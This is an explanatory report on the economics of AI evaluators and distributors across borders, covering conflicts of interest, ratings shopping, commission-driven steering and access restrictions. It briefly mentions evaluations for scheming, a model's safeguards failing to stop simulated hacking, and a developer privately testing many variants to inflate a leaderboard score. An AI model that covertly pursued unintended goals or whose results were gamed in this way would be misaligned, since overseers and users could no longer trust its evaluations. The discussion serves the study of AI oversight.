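# Independence and incentives of the intermediaries that evaluate and distribute AI systems across borders

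## Who stands between AI developers and users in other countries

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, and people in almost every country use them. A hospital manager in Seoul or Lisbon who uses one of these models did not see how its developer trained it, cannot look inside it, and would find it expensive to sue the developer over a bad result. Users and their governments therefore rely on intermediaries to evaluate and distribute the models.

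A developer is a company that builds and trains an AI model. An intermediary is an organisation that stands between the developer and those who use or regulate its AI system. Some intermediaries are evaluators, outside organisations that test the model or examine how the developer works. An evaluator that checks claims against a standard is called an auditor. Other intermediaries are distributors, such as cloud providers and national resellers, which sell access to the model to their own customers.

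### How the arrangements work

Apollo Research, a London company, tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. In 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI in San Francisco, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions. On its *Scheming research* page, Apollo reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments. Signatories must file a safety report before release, and the report should cover external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An official in Brussels therefore reads about a British company's tests of an American model on behalf of people in Poland and Spain, who bear the harm if Apollo missed something.

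An official who reads a developer's account of a test knows little about the agreement between the developer and the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Developers pay some evaluators and give others only access.

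In a variant of this arrangement, the regulator hires and pays the evaluator, and gets the results first. The European Commission did this through a tender for technical help on AI safety, worth €9.08 million in six lots according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Over three years, the consortium will supply the Commission with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026).

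In December 2025 Samsung SDS, the IT services company of the Samsung group, became the first Korean reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies. Samsung SDS reported that it signed more than ten customers within months, including the metals producer Korea Zinc. Customers pay Samsung SDS, which helps set up the product, trains staff and advises on security. OpenAI gets a share of the money, but Samsung SDS did not disclose the split when it announced the deal. The model stays with OpenAI, while Samsung SDS can see better than OpenAI what customers wanted the product for and where it fell short. When the product gives a bad answer, the Korean company that relied on it or that company's clients bear the loss.

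Governments also test AI systems themselves. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, so that anyone could run a copy. A week later the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. CAISI (2026) reported that in a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Taxpayers in the two countries paid for the assessment, and anyone can read it, including Moonshot. The institutes had limited access to K3 because of the way it was hosted, so they ran only some of their tests, whereas they could test the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched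 off. If K3 helps a criminal, the harm falls on the owner of the attacked network, who may never have been a customer of Moonshot or anyone else involved.

### Why there is a middleman at all

Distributors exist partly because they reduce the number of conversations needed to sell abroad. If ten developers each talked to a thousand companies in a foreign country, that would take 10,000 conversations. A single distributor talking to both sides would need 1,010.

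Judging quality is the harder problem. A hospital may be offered two models that look the same in a demonstration, one worth 100 to it and the other worth 40. If it cannot tell them apart and thinks each equally likely, it will pay at most 70. If the good model costs 80 to supply, its developer drops out, and a hospital that realizes this will pay no more than 40 for the other model. An evaluator who can tell the models apart and charges 5 makes the sale of the good model possible, leaving 15 for the hospital and developer to share, but only if the hospital believes the evaluator.

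Much of the information that matters about a model's safety is confidential, and even an expert needs skill to interpret it. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that publishing more information cannot replace an outside auditor who can see the confidential material. But the auditor's verdict is also hard to check. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to know whether test results hold outside the test settings. When a model later misbehaves, it is hard to tell whether the evaluator was careless or unlucky, and either way the evaluator may not lose much reputation. As a result, reputation does much less to keep AI evaluators honest than it does for, say, restaurant critics.

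Intermediaries also exist because of distance, law and language. A Korean manufacturer may want a contract under Korean law and someone who will come to the office and explain the product in Korean. OpenAI could provide that, at a cost, but Samsung SDS already has the staff and the clients.

### Principals, commissions and conflicts of interest

A family sells its house through an intermediary, an estate agent. The family is the principal, the party the intermediary is supposed to act for. The agent knows what similar houses sold for last month and how interested the callers sounded. This gives the agent an information advantage, which means knowing something that the principal or the other side of the deal does not. The agent earns a commission, a payment that depends on the sale and is usually a share of the price, in this example 1.5 per cent.

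Now a buyer offers 300,000, and the agent privately thinks that two more months of viewings would bring in 310,000. Waiting would earn the family another 9,850 after commission, but it would earn the agent only another 150 for two months' work. The agent has a strong incentive to tell the family that this is the best offer they will get, and they have no good way to check. This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which an intermediary gains by acting against the party it is supposed to serve. The commission gives the agent a reason to want a higher price, as the family does, but the extra commission is far too small to pay for the extra work.

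An intermediary is independent to the extent that its pay, access and prospects do not depend on what it reports or recommends. A real estate agent who earns a flat fee whether or not the house sells is more independent than one on commission, but may work less hard.

It is harder to say who an AI evaluator's principal is. The developer gives the evaluator access, the regulator reads the findings, and the public lives with the consequences. Apollo Research's *Governance Researcher (Expression of Interest)*, a job notice for a post in London, describes the company as "trusted by every frontier AI lab". An evaluator needs that trust because a developer will not open its systems to people it distrusts, but it is an odd thing to advertise for a company that judges those labs. The same firm can even evaluate a developer and promote its products. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting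 firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, and NPR pointed out that Accenture already had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR reported a potential conflict of interest but no distorted findings.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether an intermediary reports truthfully is mostly a question about evaluators. An evaluator can lie outright, but it can also soften a finding, leave it out, or agree to a test too short to find anything. Even if no report is false, the developer can distort the record by ratings shopping, which means asking several evaluators for a verdict and using only the most favourable one.

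A distributor can be truthful and still recommend a product that doesn't suit the customer. Samsung SDS resells ChatGPT Enterprise and also runs its own platform, FabriX. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Building AI Infrastructure Centered on Samsung Cloud*, FabriX connects companies to various language models, including Samsung's own. A customer who asks Samsung SDS which product to choose is asking a firm that may earn more from one answer than from another. The firm could therefore engage in steering, which means directing customers to the product that earns the intermediary the most. This arrangement makes steering possible but isn't evidence that it happens.

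*Will it become a rival?* FabriX raises this question as well, since a reseller learns from every customer what a competing product would need to do. The supplier can also become a rival to the reseller. OpenAI has a Korean office with its own general manager, and once Korean companies know the product, they could deal directly with OpenAI, which is called bypass. Unlike a false report, competition from a reseller may benefit the customer by adding another product to choose from. But it gives the supplier reason to worry, and the supplier may tell its distributor less as a result.

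An intermediary can do well on one of these and badly on another, so evidence about one should not count as evidence about the rest. For example, a study of auditors who slant their reports is not evidence about whether a cloud company will copy its supplier's product.

### What a border changes

These problems exist within a single country, but a border makes several of them worse, beginning with inspection. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which it considered dangerously good at finding security flaws, to a chosen group of organisations. In practice, outside governments could test only the versions Anthropic agreed to share. The UK institute tested the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe spoke to Politico, and only Germany's agency confirmed that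 it had opened talks with Anthropic. It had not been able to test the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, after months of negotiation. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did the British, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

Suing a developer is also harder from another country. A Korean customer can sue a Korean reseller at home, which is part of the reason to buy from one. Open weights remove even that option, because a company can download the model and run it without a seller. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee was arguing for a policy against those models, but copies that nobody sold are hard to count whatever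 one thinks of that policy.

The developer's own government can also cut off foreign users' access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order cited national security without specific details, and Anthropic disputed the need for it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality and so switched both models off for everybody. The US government later eased the restrictions. Export controls developed around discrete transfers, such as a shipment or a file, so they are hard to apply to a model that anyone can use over the internet. A foreign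 distributor can lose its product overnight through no fault of its own or its supplier's, and a foreign evaluator needs the goodwill of both the developer and its government.

There are also few alternative intermediaries. A Korean company that wants a large local integrator to bring in ChatGPT can choose from Samsung SDS, LG CNS and SK AX, and The Asia Business Daily's *SI Big 3 Join Forces with OpenAI* reports that all three are now OpenAI's partners. Evaluators are also scarce. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification of AI, told NPR that a few dozen organisations do this work worldwide. Governments end up hiring the same ones. For example, SecureBio, which is part of the FAR.AI consortium, had an earlier contract with CAISI to build biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). Two governments that share an evaluator may miss the same problems, and may treat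 its judgment as two independent assessments.

The last concern is home bias, a judge's tendency to treat its own country, or countries close to it, more favourably. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, it placed the model about eight months behind the American leaders and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this with the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the gap had held roughly steady, and suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. That may be true, but CAISI and Artificial Analysis used different tests, and CAISI's were partly private. Developers also have their own reasons to flatter their models in technical reports. The disagreement could reflect bias or an honest difference in method.

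### Kinds of evidence

Telling such explanations apart takes more than one kind of evidence. Economic models use assumptions about what each party knows and earns to predict what a self-interested intermediary would do, but they don't show whether real intermediaries are that selfish. Experiments can help with that question, because researchers change one thing, such as who pays the auditor, and hold the rest constant, though usually for small stakes and a short time. Studies of credit-rating agencies, factory auditors and trading companies involve real money and whole careers. However, it is hard to separate the effect of a fee from other differences between firms, and to judge how closely an AI evaluator resembles a factory auditor. Only the record of AI evaluators and distributors is about AI itself, and it covers just a few years and was written in large part by the interested companies.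 Published rules and proposals are good evidence of what lawmakers and researchers fear, but much weaker evidence of what works until somebody has enforced a rule and measured the result.

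## Economic models of evaluators paid by those they judge

In the simplest model, an evaluator compares the average cost of reporting a problem with the average cost of softening or omitting it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and finds a serious problem in the developer's new AI system. If it reports the problem plainly, there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer will drop the evaluator, an average loss of $1 million. If it softens or omits the finding, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will find out, which would cost it $10 million in lost business, an average loss of $0.5 million. An evaluator that cares only about money will therefore soften or omit the finding.

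If the chance of discovery is 15 per cent, shading costs $1.5 million and the evaluator does better to be honest. The two costs are equal at 10 per cent. More generally, the evaluator reports honestly if

*chance of losing the client × value of the client < chance of discovery × cost of discovery*

This is the honesty condition, and much of the economics of paid judges is an attempt to work out one side of it.

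Payment from a common pool, which some researchers propose for AI, changes the left side. Developers pay into a fund, and the fund's managers choose the evaluator and pay it regardless of what it reports. If the evaluator does not risk losing work over an adverse report, honesty costs it nothing, and a 5 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter shading. Even if developers have enough influence over the managers that an adverse report carries a 20 per cent risk of losing the work, honesty costs $0.4 million, slightly less than shading.

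The honesty condition leaves out people who would report the truth even at a loss to themselves. Experiments, such as one that changed how factory auditors in Gujarat, India, were paid, can help estimate how common such people are.

### Why honest verdicts have to be expensive

The $10 million in the example stands for future profit, which the evaluator loses if clients stop trusting it. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) worked out how large that profit has to be to keep the evaluator honest.

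In his model, a new producer arrives in every period with one item to sell. The item's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A buyer who knew the quality would pay exactly that much, but only the producer knows it. Without certification, buyers pay the average, 0.5. A certifier can inspect the item at a cost *c* and announce its quality for a price *p*. Producers with quality above 2*p* buy the certificate. The rest sell without one and get *p*, the average quality of the uncertified items.

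The certifier can also offer, before inspecting anything, to certify the item as perfect in return for a bribe. A producer with a poor item gets *p* without a certificate and 1 with a false one, so it will pay up to 1 − *p*. Buyers learn the true quality once they use the item, and after one false certificate they never trust the certifier again. Honesty pays if

δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) ≥ λ(1 − *p*)

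The left side is the profit from all future honest work. In each period the certifier expects to sell 1 − 2*p* certificates at a margin of *p* − *c*, and the discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar next period. The right side is the bribe, and λ is the fraction of it that the certifier can enjoy. λ is 1 for cash and lower for less convenient forms of bribe, such as the lucrative side deals that Enron allegedly gave the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for approving its false accounts.

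Suppose inspection costs nothing and λ equals 1. If the certifier charges 0.05, it stays honest only if δ is at least 0.955, so it has to be very patient. At 0.25, the price an ordinary monopolist would choose, a δ of 0.857 is enough. At 0.29 the threshold falls slightly further, to 0.854, because a higher price pushes better items into the uncertified group, which raises the price of a poor item there and so shrinks the bribe. Strausz's most surprising result is that honest certification can require a price above the monopoly price. In this example that effect is tiny, and nearly all the benefit comes from having a decent margin.

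Strausz also concludes that honest certification favours a single certifier. If two certifiers split the work equally at a price of 0.25, each has half as much future profit to lose, but the bribe from any one producer is as big as before, so the threshold for δ rises to 0.923. A single certifier can therefore stay honest at a lower price than two can, and price competition tends to leave only one. Producers hire an outside certifier instead of building their own reputations for the same reason. If ten producers take turns selling, each needs a δ of 0.960 before buyers can believe its claims. A certifier serving all ten can take only one bribe at a time, but it risks losing the future profit from all of them.

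The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated accounting from consulting in the United States after the Enron scandal. Strausz argued that this might make capture more likely, since an accountant with less future income has less to lose. This bears on AI auditing because Brundage and colleagues want to restrict the non-audit services that AI auditors can sell. Strausz's argument is strongest for consulting work that a scandal would destroy, and weak for consulting sold to the company under audit, which can cancel the contract after an honest report. In the honesty condition, such a contract raises the value of the client, which makes shading more attractive.

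### How much the certifier chooses to reveal

Strausz studied a certifier that might lie, whereas Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers that choose how much of what they learn to reveal. In Lizzeri's model, sellers know how good their products are and buyers do not. Lizzeri found that a monopoly certifier can do best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

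Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, explain the logic with a certificate that contains no information. Suppose buyers value products at anywhere from 0 to 100, with an average of 50, and the certifier sells a blank certificate for just under 50 (again, invented figures). Buyers assume that a seller without a certificate has the worst product, and offer nothing. Nearly every seller therefore buys one, certified products sell for 50, and the certifier keeps almost all the money. A seller whose product is worth 90 would like to prove it, but no one sells a certificate that would do so.

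A rival certifier could sell that proof. If it charged the seller 30 for a full report, she would end up with 60 instead of almost nothing. Once the best sellers leave, the blank certificate is worth less, so the next best have a reason to leave too. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation.

The blank certificate works only if buyers treat every uncertified product as worthless. Companies buy many AI products that no outsider has evaluated, so no AI evaluator has that power yet. An evaluator might gain some of that power if a law required its approval before a product could be sold.

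The assumption that sellers know their own quality also fits AI badly, since a developer may not know whether its model would deceive users in some unusual situation. Celik and Strausz's model allows for this. The seller has only a hunch about quality. The certifier can reveal that hunch by watching which certificate the seller picks from a menu, and it can also run tests that tell everybody something new. They find that a monopoly certifier reveals the hunch completely but supplies too little new testing, even when the tests are free. If it offers informative tests to sellers with weak products, sellers with strong products are tempted to pick that option too, because they are more likely to pass. The certifier would then have to cut its price for the strong sellers, so it tests less instead. In one of their worked examples it does no testing at all. This is discouraging for AI safety, where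 evaluators are needed mostly for new tests.

Many reformers want to replace fees that depend on the verdict with flat fees. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a certifier who can also redesign its reports earns the same profit either way. With a flat fee, sellers of poor products will not pay for a report that exposes them, so the certifier gives some good and bad products the same grade. Trade is as efficient as before, but the public learns less. The model assumes that the certifier neither lies nor does careless work, so it does not contradict the argument that flat fees keep certifiers from shading their verdicts. It suggests that a rule about fees should come with a rule about what reports must contain.

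Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier who reveals less precise information is harder to bribe. According to *Coarse Grades*, Underwriters Laboratory and similar certifiers limit what they reveal, giving participating firms a pass/fail label and typically keeping the exact test results confidential.

### Ratings shopping

In Strausz's model the certifier publishes every verdict, but in practice a client can often keep one unpublished. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models bond-rating agencies whose clients can do this. A company wants to sell an investment, which is either good and never fails or bad and sometimes fails. The agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is and proposes a rating. The company pays only if it publishes the rating, and it never pays for a bad one. An agency that tells the truth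 about a bad investment therefore always loses the fee, so it inflates the rating whenever the fee is larger than the expected loss from getting caught. This is the honesty condition with the chance of losing the client set to 100 per cent.

Some investors in the model see through inflated ratings, while others trust them. Inflation is more profitable when more investors are trusting, and Bolton and colleagues expect more of it in booms, when there are more such investors and a failure that would expose the agency is less likely. They also find that an agency inflates ratings more for clients that bring it more business. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025) find inflation on a trading platform that rates its sellers and takes a commission on sales, because the platform gains whenever a flattering rating leads to a purchase. An online marketplace that both ranked AI models and sold access to them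 would have the same incentive.

A second rating agency gives a company another chance at a good rating, although two opinions also contain more information than one. Suppose that an honest evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous AI model 20 per cent of the time. If evaluators make their mistakes independently, a developer that asks two of them and can hide a refusal gets at least one clearance 36 per cent of the time. With five evaluators, the figure is 67 per cent. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies produce a less efficient market than one honest agency, as long as enough investors are trusting. However, two honest agencies are better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. A rule that companies must buy both ratings would be better still, because nobody could hide a verdict and no agency's pay would depend on the rating it gave.

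In 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three big rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay upfront, before seeing a rating. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agencies' incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop around unless agencies must disclose every rating. Upfront fees also give an agency little reason to spend money on careful work, because it collects the same amount whatever rating it gives, so somebody has to check its methods. A common pool for AI evaluators would have the same problem.

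Ratings shopping can inflate published ratings even when every rater is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009), every agency gives an unbiased estimate, but the company can pay for one or two private ratings and then decide which to publish. Suppose a product deserves a score of 60 and raters are typically off by 10 points in either direction. The higher of two scores averages about 65.6, and the highest of five about 71.6. If the product is so simple that raters are typically off by only one point, the higher of two scores averages 60.6. Shopping is therefore more worthwhile for complex products, which Skreta and Veldkamp define as those with noisier ratings. But when ratings become extremely noisy, investors mostly ignore them and companies stop paying for them.

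The result depends on investors not correcting for the missing ratings. If they did, they would treat a missing rating as bad news, and companies would publish every rating. Skreta and Veldkamp defend the assumption by pointing out that complex mortgage products were new, so investors' experience came from simpler ones whose ratings had been reliable. Buyers of AI systems have even less experience to go on. In the model, making buyers pay for ratings reduces the bias, but buyers can free-ride on each other's information, and the market for ratings may collapse. Economists have studied real bond ratings under both arrangements.

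A similar problem already exists in AI, where a developer can send many versions of a model to a single judge. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Testing many variants can raise a developer's best score even if no voter is biased. Singh and colleagues, who documented Meta's tests, estimated by simulation that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

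Competition among evaluators makes verdicts more informative in Lizzeri's model but less informative in these later ones. I think the difference that matters for AI is who controls publication. Developers can usually influence what evaluators publish, and Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. If a developer can choose its evaluators and withhold their reports, adding evaluators probably makes the public record worse.

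### Is reputation enough?

The standard defence of paid evaluators is that their business depends on their credibility. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, notes that people generally assume certifiers have a profit motive to be accurate, and questions whether they do. There is a decent case for the assumption. Arthur Andersen was punished severely after Enron, losing its clients and giving up auditing public companies, and Strausz observes that documented cases of capture are relatively rare. Bolton and colleagues also find that an agency is more honest when it expects large profits later, and AI evaluators should expect them because their market is young and growing.

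Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined this defence in a formal model and found that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Suppose the $10 million penalty in the first example is a year's income, with $8 million from simple work and $2 million from judging AI models. With a 15 per cent chance of discovery, this evaluator is honest. A specialist that earns only the $2 million has much less to lose, but honesty still costs it $1 million on average, so it will shade its judgements even if the chance of discovery is 45 per cent.

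Mathis and colleagues also find that when complex products are a major source of income, an agency always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. It first rates honestly to build trust, then exploits that trust for profit. As evidence, they show that the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top AAA rating rose over the eight years before they wrote. That fits their model, but it also fits honest agencies using bad forecasts. Their remedy, which resembles the common pool, is a "platform-pays" system in which a central platform, rather than the issuer, pays the agency.

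On this reasoning, a big accounting or consulting firm would be a safer AI evaluator than a small specialist, because a scandal would put its other business at risk. But some of that other business may come from the company it is evaluating, as happened with Andersen.

Bolton and colleagues point out that the rating agencies did not collapse after 2007 as Andersen had, although many of their AAA ratings had failed. Three agencies dominated the industry, and investors who wanted a rating had few alternatives. Strausz favors having few certifiers so that each has a lot to lose, but this only works if buyers can do without one that lies. A regulator that needs an evaluation before it can act, and knows of only two firms able to do it, may have to keep using a firm despite serious lapses.

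### Do the assumptions hold for AI evaluators?

Strausz assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate, but acknowledges that imperfect detection needs a more complicated theory. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell, whenever an investment fails, whether the agency lied, and they call this "somewhat extreme". This assumption is even more extreme for AI, since a danger may never show itself and a dishonest evaluator is hard to tell from an unlucky one. If there is a 25 per cent chance of a visible failure and a 20 per cent chance that anyone traces it back to a shaded report, the chance of discovery is 5 per cent. At that level, the evaluator in the first example shades its report.

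The small number of clients is also a problem. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that American regulators examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 per cent of the business, a concentration that worried Bolton and colleagues. There are fewer than 12 leading AI developers. An evaluator with four clients that pay it equally loses a quarter of its income if one of them leaves.

The effect of the small audience is less clear. The people who read AI evaluations closely are mostly developers, officials and researchers, who are harder to fool than the trusting investors in the economic models, and news spreads quickly among them. But the developers are also potential clients, and they may value an evaluator's discretion as much as its accuracy. A VoxEU column about rating agencies argues more generally that caring about reputation is different from caring about reliable ratings. An evaluator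 that finds a danger in an AI model that everyone else considers safe will look foolish if nothing goes wrong, so it may keep quiet to protect its reputation.

The biggest difference between AI evaluators and the judges in these models is access. A rating agency that loses a client can still read that client's public accounts. AI developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing that access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026). Legal threats also discourage honesty, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends legal protection so that evaluators have less reason to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. A developer can also grant access but withhold information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*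 (2026) recommends that evaluators be free to report "insufficient evidence", so that a developer cannot get a pass this way.

The honesty condition can also include the value of access to the developer. Suppose that the evaluator in the first example also gets $1 million a year in grants for research that it can only do with the developer's cooperation. An adverse report now puts $3 million at risk, so honesty costs $1.5 million on average. Shading costs the same when the chance of discovery is 15 per cent, so an evaluator that had a clear incentive to be honest is now indifferent between the two. With a common pool, the $2 million fee is safe, but the developer can still shut the evaluator out and end the grants. Honesty then costs $0.5 million, the same as shading at a 5 per cent chance of discovery. If discovery is less likely than that, the evaluator shades its report even though the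 developer no longer pays it.

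## Economic models of distributors: commissions, private information and competing with the supplier

Economists can model a distributor's advice much like an evaluator's verdict, by comparing what the distributor gains from bad advice with what it risks losing.

### When steering pays

In an invented example, a distributor sells access to a developer's model for $100 and keeps a commission of $16. It also sells its own model at the same price, with a margin of $40. A customer's work suits the developer's model better, but steering the customer to the distributor's own model would earn the distributor $24 more now. The customer may then notice the poor fit and leave, which would cost the distributor $150 in future profit. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, the expected loss is $30, so the distributor recommends the developer's model. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is only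 $15, and the distributor recommends its own.

In general, a distributor that cares only about money steers if

*extra profit from the worse match > chance of losing the customer × customer's future value*

Here the two sides are equal at 16 per cent. The chance depends largely on whether customers can tell that they have the wrong product. A company that has used only one model has nothing to compare it with and may blame AI in general for poor results.

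The distributor in this example knows which model suits the customer, but usually it would have to guess. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, modelled an adviser who guesses. There are two products, A and B, and the adviser privately estimates the chance *q* that A is the better match. The suppliers pay commissions *f*A and *f*B on each sale, and the adviser loses *w* if the customer ends up with the wrong product. The adviser recommends A if

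*q* ≥ 1/2 − (*f*A − *f*B) / 2*w*

If the commissions are equal, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to fit. The loss *w* could be a fine, lost future business, or the discomfort of a doctor who has prescribed the wrong treatment.

In the example above, the difference in pay is $24, and with a 20 per cent chance of losing the customer, *w* is $30. This gives a threshold of 0.1, so a distributor that would not steer a customer it knows to be mismatched will still recommend its own model to anyone for whom that model has at least a 10 per cent chance of being the better choice. When *w* is $15, the threshold falls below zero and the distributor recommends its own model to every customer. A lot of steering probably happens in doubtful cases, where sales staff can tell themselves that they may be right.

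A distributor's managers may want less steering of customers than their staff do, since the company bears the loss when a customer leaves. In *Misselling through Agents*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) studied salespeople who both look for customers and advise them. A bonus for each sale makes them look harder, but also rewards them for selling to people the product does not suit. The firm weighs its expected losses from these bad sales against the cost of motivating its staff another way, so even a well-run firm may tolerate some bad advice.

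### Competing through commissions

A developer can respond to steering by raising the commission. In the 10 per cent case, the distributor stops steering if it rises from $16 to just over $25. But the developer then pays the extra $9 on every sale, including those it would have made anyway.

Inderst and Ottaviani found that this kind of competition can be harmless. If two suppliers have the same costs, they have the same reason to raise their commissions, so the adviser has no reason to favour either, however large the commissions are. The difference between commissions biases advice, so a distributor that earns 30 per cent on every model it sells may give better advice than one that earns 5 per cent on some and 10 per cent on others.

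A supplier with lower costs has a larger margin on each sale and so more reason to bid for recommendations. This is efficient up to a point, because if two products are almost equally likely to suit a customer, it makes sense to recommend the one that costs less to supply.

### Why disclosure and caps can backfire

Inderst and Ottaviani found that making suppliers disclose hidden commissions always lowers the commissions but doesn't always improve the advice intermediaries give.

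Some invented figures in their equations show why. A product is worth 100 to a customer it suits and nothing to one it doesn't. A costs 10 to supply and B costs 26. The adviser's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and customers can only buy what the adviser recommends. A bad match costs the adviser 20. Because A is cheaper to supply, it is efficient for 58 per cent of customers to get it. When commissions are hidden, A's supplier pays about 38 and B's pays about 36, and A gets 57 per cent of customers. When they are disclosed, the commissions fall to 13 and 11, and A's share falls to 55 per cent.

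Commissions fall when customers can see them. If A's supplier raises its commission, customers trust a recommendation of A less and will pay less for A, so the supplier loses on the price as well as paying the higher commission. This effect is stronger for A than for B, because the adviser recommends A even to some people whom B would probably suit better. The gap between the two commissions therefore shrinks, and some customers who should have got A get B instead.

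If the adviser loses only 5 from a bad match, A gets 62 per cent of customers when commissions are hidden, which is too many, and 57 per cent when they are disclosed, which is nearly right. Disclosure therefore helps when advisers have little to lose from bad advice. Ottaviani told Kellogg Insight, in *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation does not matter.

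Disclosure does little harm in the example, wasting less than 0.1 per customer on a product worth up to 100. In the case where it helps, it saves about 0.2. Its much larger effect is to move about 25 per sale from the adviser to the suppliers. Customers gain none of this, because the suppliers in the model charge them everything the product is worth to them on average.

The results also assume that customers can work out from the commissions how far to trust the advice, and that suppliers disclose everything they give advisers. But suppliers can reward an adviser by paying for research or for training courses in expensive resorts, which are harder to disclose in full, and many customers don't suspect a conflict of interest at all. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *How (not) to Pay for Advice*, argue that suppliers may prefer commissions to a flat fee from the customer because commissions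 let them exploit unsuspecting customers. They find that commissions also arise when customers are wary, although everyone then knows that the advice is biased.

Caps on commissions have a similar drawback. If a regulator capped hidden commissions at 10 in the example, both suppliers would pay 10 and A's share would fall to 50 per cent. A cap can still help if the cheaper supplier was getting too many customers.

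For AI, the bigger problem with a cap on commissions is that it doesn't cover the margin a distributor earns on its own model. If a cap holds the developer's commission at $16 while the distributor makes $40 on its own model, the developer cannot raise its commission to $25 to stop the distributor from steering customers toward that model. Disclosure rules have the same gap unless they also require the distributor to reveal what it earns on its own products.

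### What the middleman's margin pays for

Some of a distributor's income pays for knowledge that customers couldn't easily get themselves. *Middlemen as Experts* (Biglaiser, 1993) showed that a middleman can make a market more efficient when buyers cannot judge quality. It helps if the middleman can spread the cost of checking quality over many customers. Suppose it costs $50,000 to test whether a model handles Korean contracts reliably, and each customer would gain $5,000 from knowing the result. No customer would pay for the test alone, but a distributor with 100 such customers could cover it at $500 each.

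Biglaiser and Li (2018) found in *Middlemen* that an expert middleman can strengthen or weaken a seller's incentive to make a good product. In their model, the seller's effort determines quality, and effort is lowest when the middleman judges quality perfectly or when there are many middlemen. A plausible reason is that a seller works hard only if better quality brings it more money, and a middleman that knows the quality may keep much of that money.

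How the two sides divide the money depends on how easily each could find someone else to deal with. Antràs and Costinot (2011), in *Intermediated Trade*, modelled farmers on an island who grow coffee or sugar and can sell it only through a trader. It takes time to find a trader, so a farmer who has found one would rather accept a low price than start searching again. The trader's share of the value is

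α = β − (1 − β)(θ − 1)τ / *v*

β is the trader's bargaining power, on a scale from 0 to 1. θ is the number of traders looking for farmers divided by the number of farmers looking for traders. τ is what it costs a trader to stay in business, and *v* is the value of the goods.

Suppose the goods are worth 100, staying in business costs 10 and β is 0.5. The trader takes 50 per cent if there are as many traders searching as farmers, 40 per cent if there are three traders for each farmer, and 52.5 per cent if there is one trader for every two farmers.

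A small company in a poorer country that tries to sell a specialized AI model abroad through an American cloud marketplace is more like these farmers than OpenAI is. The company may have few ways to reach foreign customers, while the marketplace would lose little without it. OpenAI has an office in Korea and already works with all three of the country's large integrators.

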